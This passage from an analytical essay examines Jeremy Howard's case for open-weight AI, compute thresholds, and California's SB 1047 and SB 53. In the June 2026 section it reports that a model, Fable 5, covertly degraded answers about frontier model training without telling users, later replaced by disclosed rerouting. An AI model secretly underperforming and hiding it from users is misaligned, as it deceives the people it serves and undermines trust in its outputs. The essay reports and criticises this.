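Howard also underestimated how much rivals can learn through what he called a small window into the model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, as the Stanford group did in 2023. The White House has accused the Chinese firm Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A restricted service can therefore help outsiders catch up, though they still need enough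 chips for training.

### Leaks and surveillance

Howard wrote that model weights are trivially easy to copy and can be shared for free. That makes a lasting monopoly less likely. He added that hundreds of companies could afford to train their own model, at about $100 million for one like GPT-4. He answered that the "haves" would include organised crime and governments as well as big companies, while people who obeyed the law would go without. This is consistent, but it describes power held by many groups that might misuse it, which is a different danger from rule by a few companies.

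Howard's point about theft is also in tension with his claim about self-improvement. If the labs improve their models quickly, a stolen copy soon falls behind, and a thief without a data centre can use it but can't do much to improve it. Fast improvement therefore makes concentrated power more likely and makes leaks less effective as a remedy. An old copy could still be dangerous, though, and Howard was right to take theft seriously. Anthropic thinks that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

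Howard's claim about surveillance is weaker. He wrote that "bombing data centers and global surveillance of all computers" was the only way to get the compliance the white paper sought. He quoted Shavit's remark, from a separate paper, that policing people's personal computers would be highly unacceptable. But Shavit concluded from this that governments should leave consumer devices alone and monitor large collections of specialised chips.

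Some arithmetic shows why that is possible. Suppose a good gaming card sustains 5 × 10¹³ operations a second. To reach the white paper's 10²⁶ operations, it would need

10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹³) = 2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 63,000 years.

Around 250,000 cards could do it in three months if they lost no time exchanging results. In practice they would lose a lot, because each card can hold only a slice of a large model and the cards would have to exchange results over home internet connections. Howard is right that enough gaming hardware exists, and he cites Folding@Home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. But nobody can recruit 250,000 volunteers in secret. A government could find the organisers without searching anyone's home, though it might not be able to stop them if they were abroad.

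Decentralised training does work on a smaller scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which gives

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations,

or about 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. The machines were also data-centre GPUs, which a government can trace much more easily than gaming computers.

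But Howard's objection gets stronger with time, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. In a November 2026 video for investors, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained that a fourfold saving lets the company train the same model with 25 units of computation instead of 100, and that such savings multiply (Willison, 2026). Five fourfold savings would reduce 10²⁶ operations to about 10²³, not far above the number used to train INTELLECT-1. Watching large clusters can delay the spread of a given ability by some years, but to prevent it for good, governments would eventually have to watch much smaller machines, as Howard feared.

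Howard warned that the EU's AI Act "may effectively ban" open foundation models, his term for general-purpose models that others can adapt, but it has not done so. The act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. It does not require a licence to train a model or publish its weights. It exempts developers of free, open models from most of the paperwork, though they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. These duties cost money and may discourage some companies from publishing their largest models.

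### Whether wide access favours defenders

The best evidence for Howard's hope comes from computer security. When the model-hosting company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July 2026, it could not get closed American tools to analyse the attacker's code. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which processed more than 17,000 actions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the incident an argument against closed access. A month earlier, around 100 security leaders had protested that the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took the best models away from defenders. Safeguards often cannot distinguish defenders from attackers, because both ask about the same weaknesses.

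Restricted access has also helped defenders. Before Anthropic offered any model of this class to the public, it let selected organisations use one to search important software for flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks, and finding flaws became quicker than fixing them. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have found many of those flaws before anyone fixed them. Howard saw the value of such a delay in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

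Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, compares open models with the open-source software behind most of the internet. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, as Willison notes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Like Howard, they warn that a few closed models would leave a few providers in control of critical technology, and they expect a broad community to find weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories include OpenAI and Google. In 2023 Howard had stressed how many of the white paper's authors had connections to those two companies, and he expected its rules to entrench such firms. The two companies' signatures show that large AI companies don't always lobby for restrictions, though they don't prove him wrong about who would benefit from the rules.

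Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while even the best defence would take years to organise. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

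One of Anthropic's tests with Mythos 5 supports both men's arguments. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The test was small, but it suggests that AI can spread expertise among defenders, as Howard hopes. Anthropic also considered the result the strongest sign that the model might help people develop new weapons, since an attacker could use it to make up for missing specialists.

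So wide access probably favours defenders where they can make repairs as fast as attackers can strike. Defenders can often do this with software if they get a head start, but are much less likely to manage it in a pandemic.

### If AI is more like a bomb than a vote

Howard wrote in a footnote that he had not seen the problem of the power gap "mentioned or addressed anywhere". Cullen O'Keefe, one of the white paper's lead authors, has since agreed that the paper should have said more about centralisation, but he denies that he and his co-authors ignored the problem. The paper acknowledges Howard's main points on a page near the end, and O'Keefe's first major publication in the field was about advanced AI giving too much power to too few people. He found the tone of Howard's essay needlessly hostile, but he thinks the essay improved the debate and often cites it.

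O'Keefe's main objection concerns what happens if Howard is wrong. At a seminar in July 2023, the white paper's authors asked Howard whether he would still publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like voting. He replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe accepts that as a reasonable belief, but it leaves open what the policy should be if some system proves to be like one. The objection is strong because Howard's argument considers only the case where AI becomes powerful. The more powerful he assumes AI will be, the harder it is to rule out that some models will be too dangerous to publish.

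The essay offers a partial answer. Howard proposes protecting the equipment an attacker needs, such as a DNA printer, and using AI to find out what needs protecting. This could work well against weapons that require rare equipment, but would do little against the attack Amodei describes, which uses widely available materials.

Alexander instead suggests waiting. He expects the first attacks with open-weight models to be small and governments to react strongly to them. He admits that AI might improve so fast that the first serious biological attack is huge. Waiting has another weakness, since a government can ban new releases after an attack but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

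### The June 2026 posts

Howard returned to the subject of AI self-improvement when Anthropic released Fable 5. The company had put hidden limits on the help Fable gave with building frontier language models. For instance, if someone asked about systems for training very large models, the software could alter the request or adjust the model's internal calculations to make the answer worse, without telling the user. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

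In a 10 June response preserved in Willison (2026), Howard proposed that the lab with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research but let all others do so. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, adding that it would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for such research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. He said that he himself did not want to slow self-improvement and would "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

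Anthropic's documents support most of the charge. The company reported that its own staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, and the hidden limits, as it originally described them, amount to sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised within about a day. After the change, users whose requests triggered the limits got an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice saying so. Anthropic kept the restriction, explaining that it did not want to speed up developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. It also said it was worried about accelerating AI development overall, but its own use of the model contributes to that acceleration.

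The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because Anthropic never promised the unilateral restraint that Howard's rule requires. Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that it would expect to slow or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In its view, one lab pausing alone would mainly change who is ahead.

The rule would not stop the frontier from advancing either. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some test and the closest rival's scores 95. The rival may use the leader's model for research, which helps it train one that scores 105. The rule now applies to the new leader, and the old one can use the better model to overtake it again. Progress might be slower than if the strongest lab could use its own best model, but the lead would change hands more often, which would suit Howard's concern about power. Even so, only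 labs with enough chips to train frontier models could take part. Opening self-improvement to everyone, as Howard prefers, would require sharing computers as well as weights.

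## The case against SB 1047 and rules on model weights

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in early 2024. The bill set duties for developers of the largest models, both before they trained a model and before they used or released it. It did not require licences, which Howard had attacked the year before.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training the model, its developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, or offering it to others, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone cause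 one. The main critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Similar damage by a model acting with little human supervision also counted. The bill prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Legislators softened the bill considerably on the way:

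| | March 2024 | June 2024 amendments | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | the same |
| Standard for developers | reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities, or add safeguards | reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Shutdown | a "kill switch" for the model | the model, and derivatives the developer controls | only models and derivatives the developer controls |
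| Reporting | certificate under penalty of perjury | the same, with outside audits from 2028 | signed statement, with outside audits from 2026 |

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million, plus any damages.

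### Howard's proposal to regulate use

On 29 April, Howard sent the bill's authors a comment titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, which he called a personal submission, not an official Answer.AI statement. In it, he repeated his point that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't rule out misuse. If the makers of such tools are liable for misuse, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will make them. He wanted California to regulate how people use AI instead, especially in high-stakes areas such as medicine, policing and essential infrastructure.

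He also called the definition of a covered model extremely broad. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold that no known model had reached, but his concern about the clause on similar performance was reasonable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, also found that clause unclear. As training became more efficient, the clause could have covered much cheaper models.

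In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (17 June 2024), Howard distinguished releasing a model from deploying it. Releasing a model means giving its weights and code to somebody else, free or for money. Deploying it means creating and running a system that uses them. For example, GPT-4o was a model, while ChatGPT was a system that contained it and a second model for moderation. The code that runs Meta's Llama 3 is under 300 lines of arithmetic, and Howard argued that neither code nor weights do any harm until someone connects the model to inputs and lets its outputs influence something.

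He therefore wanted the law to regulate the deployment of models rather than their release. Regulators can test a deployed system as people use it, and its operator can add human oversight, appeals, and filters on inputs and outputs. Rules on release would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to their models and keep the weights. They would mainly burden competitors that release their weights.

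Howard also counts internal use as deployment, and sees no safety reason to treat it differently. His scheme would therefore cover a lab that lets an unreleased model write its code or run its experiments, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It would apply even during training if engineers connected the unfinished model to outside systems to evaluate it. This is stricter than the final bill, which exempted reasonable evaluation from its pre-use tests but applied them to other internal work. Howard and Wiener disagreed about release and about duties that begin before training, but they agreed more about labs' use of their own models than the public argument suggested.

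The fact that weights are only numbers does little to settle whether developers should be free to release them. Howard himself accepts that people can do harm with weights. Once developers release a model, they can no longer decide who gets it, and the law can only threaten to punish people who misuse their copies. Howard replied that theft, illegal profiling and making illicit drugs are already crimes, with or without AI. Criminal law works when punishment deters offenders and the police can catch them before they do too much damage, but it is much less reassuring when the threat is an engineered disease.

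Two days later, in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024), Howard conceded that a law on systems would only stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident, not a bad actor from causing it on purpose. He presented the choice as one between central control and wide access, which helps "good guys" and "bad guys" alike. His concession is hard to reconcile with his statement on 17 June that leaving release out of the law would not reduce safety, because deliberate mass harm was one of the main things SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

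His proposal suits the harms he and Thomas had long put first. An agency that runs a welfare algorithm is easy to find, and a law can require it to test the system and hear appeals. The proposal is less suited to preventing a biological attack, because a person planning one will not submit a system for inspection.

### Whether the bill covered base models

Howard also argued that SB 1047, as it stood in mid-June, would cover almost nothing. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". In his view, a base model does not fit this definition because its training only teaches it to predict missing words. More than 99% of the computation normally goes into training the base model, so fine-tuning it into a product would use too little to reach the bill's threshold.

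Howard explained in the note of 19 June how this had happened. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had told him that the wording came from another bill, AB 2885, which was meant to give California one definition of AI. He said that bill's sources all defined systems. The Senate committee's analysis supports him, listing five earlier definitions from American, European and international bodies that all describe a system. Howard suggested changing "model" to "system" throughout and adding up the computation behind all the models in a system.

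He was right about the origin of the wording, but his conclusion about base models is doubtful. The definition depended on what a model's outputs *can* do and didn't mention the purpose of training. A base model infers from a passage how to continue it, and the continuation can influence people or software. Courts are also reluctant to read a law in a way that leaves it almost nothing to govern. Supporters assumed that the amount of computation determined whether the bill covered a model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander wrote that GPT-4 would fall below the threshold and GPT-5 would probably be above it.

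A later study, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), gives Howard more support on the general problem. Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's successive revisions blurred the line between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them, while a system adds an interface for receiving inputs and delivering outputs, and whatever connects the parts. Like Howard, they hold that a model has no contact with an environment until someone builds it into a system.

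But a base model clearly counts as a model under their definition, and they see nothing wrong with giving its developer legal duties. They want clear definitions so that each duty falls on whoever controls the relevant part. By that test, SB 1047 needed a better definition of a model, but Wiener could still have regulated models.

The bill's final text largely removed the doubt about whether it covered base models. It applied the disputed wording to "artificial intelligence" and did not separately define "artificial intelligence model". It described model weights as numbers that training adjusts and that help turn inputs into outputs, which fits a base model well. Howard had warned against this kind of fix because he thought open developers could not comply with a law that clearly covered base models.

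### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Howard's best example concerns Qwen 2, an open-weight model from China. When the programmer Leonard Lin asked it about Taiwan, it answered that Taiwan had never been a country. It called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie. Dolphin, a version that other developers had fine-tuned, described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed, and estimated that a million or more people had been detained in Xinjiang. The fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the time spent training Qwen 2.

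In June the bill made the original developer responsible for a modified copy unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original computation. If time stands in for computation, the figures for a model just at the bill's threshold are

0.03% × 10²⁶ = 3 × 10²² operations for a change like Dolphin's, and

25% × 10²⁶ = 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations before responsibility moves.

The second number is more than 800 times the first. A stranger could completely change the model's behaviour, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

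The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the same doubt when it reviewed the bill. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it compared a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training with the roughly 200,000 tokens at which, according to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model. The first figure is 65 million times the second, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear" developers could vouch for a model across so wide a range. It nevertheless replaced the 25% rule with a fixed figure of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly higher for a model at the threshold, and let a state body revise the number from 2027.

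The final text added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must cost over $10 million. In his sympathetic summary, *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz took this to mean that the original developer stays responsible for anything cheaper. Read literally, however, the clause that defines fine-tuned derivatives includes only those that cost more than $10 million, which would leave out a cheap one like Dolphin. That was probably a drafting error, since the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications. Howard's objection therefore still applied after the amendments, at least on the reading the bill's supporters preferred.

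The example is limited as evidence about catastrophic harm. Qwen 2's original training data presumably covered Taiwan and Xinjiang, and Dolphin's developers changed how the model answered questions about them. Howard writes in another passage that the developers started from the base model, in which case they may have skipped the Chinese company's political tuning. Either way, the example shows that refusals are easy to remove or avoid, but not that a few hours of fine-tuning can give a model dangerous knowledge it never had.

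### Whether a model can be made safe before release

Howard's note of 19 June rests on one premise, that nobody can "reasonably guarantee" the safety of a model before it is part of a system. He called this a mathematical necessity and concluded that a law requiring proof of safety before release would ban the release of all open frontier models.

SB 1047 never required developers to guarantee safety. The March version came closest, because developers could avoid most of its duties only if they could reasonably exclude the possibility of dangerous capabilities. Those who couldn't could still proceed with safeguards if no unreasonable risk remained. The June version required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or even practical certainty. By August the standard was reasonable care, which is familiar from negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of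 the developer's safety plan and testing, and how they compared with those of similar companies.

The bill also did not cover most of the misuse that Howard had in mind when he compared models to pens and printing presses. A developer would not have been in breach if someone had used its open model to write a blackmail note. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

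Howard's fear still had a basis, because SB 1047 could have blocked the release of open models with dangerous abilities that no safeguard could contain. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and anybody could cheaply remove its refusals, publishing its weights would have been very hard to defend as reasonable care. Developers would also have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and a cautious legal department might have held back safer models too.

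Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, considered this a modest burden. He publicly supported the bill in the summer of 2024, including in a joint letter with Geoffrey Hinton and others. They regarded it as a light first step because developers would assess their own models and wouldn't need official permission to train or release them. The leading companies had already promised to run similar tests voluntarily. Bengio's argument counters the charge that SB 1047 was a disguised licensing law. It is less helpful to an open developer whose tests find a dangerous ability, because a company that keeps its weights private can put filters around the model, while an open developer can't make anyone use them.

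Research since then has weakened Howard's premise. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data for a set of fairly small language models. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, so their safety didn't depend on refusals that an attacker could remove. They resisted a good deal of further training on the missing subject, much more than models with safeguards added afterwards, and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. Howard had written that a developer can install safeguards in a system but has no equivalent for a model. Filtering is a partial equivalent. The models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

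Open-source developers feared that the shutdown duty would require a switch to turn off copies on other people's computers, which nobody can build into freely downloadable weights. The final text limited the duty to the training run and to models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model also had to be able to cut off those customers. Neither rule covered a copy on a privately owned machine. This met the objection but left the bill with no way to recall a dangerous open model, so safety depended on the developer's decision whether to release it.

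### The veto and what replaced the bill

Both houses passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill classified models by cost and computation, which could give the public a false sense of security because small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

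That second reason is close to Howard's April proposal. But Newsom did not mention open-weight models, and he rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences. His worry about small models could also justify a broader law than Wiener's.

Newsom's doubts about regulating models by computation were reasonable. Wiener had chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because no model had yet been trained with that much, and the next generation might be dangerous. But as training gets more efficient, equally capable models can fall below that threshold. A state agency could have lowered it from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, so more models would have fallen outside the bill as training got cheaper. Howard's alternative has the same weakness, because it would have kept a compute threshold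 and applied it to the total computation behind each system.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill much narrower than its predecessor. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up incident reporting, and protects whistleblowers. The law does not repeat SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. An explainer on the bill, *sb 53 faqs*, adds that open developers need shutdown procedures only for models they control and face no penalty for failing to report misuse they could not have known about.

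SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), thus leaves companies free to publish weights, which was Howard's main concern, but it regulates developers rather than users. It also keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so it could face the same problem when training gets more efficient. It again defines an "artificial intelligence model" in the words that Howard had criticised as meant for systems.

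### Reliance on Chinese models

In June 2024, Howard considered two Chinese models, Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, generally stronger than Llama 3, the best open-weight model from California. He predicted that if California restricted the release of models, open development would move elsewhere, and Americans who wanted full access to a model would increasingly depend on Chinese ones.

By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and Hugging Face had used one of them, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack on its own systems. Howard had feared this dependence and predicted that SB 1047 would cause it, but it came about even though the bill was defeated. Part of the reason is that the strongest American labs chose to keep the weights of their best models private, as most already did when he wrote. SB 1047 might have widened the Chinese lead by discouraging Meta or others from publishing large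 models.
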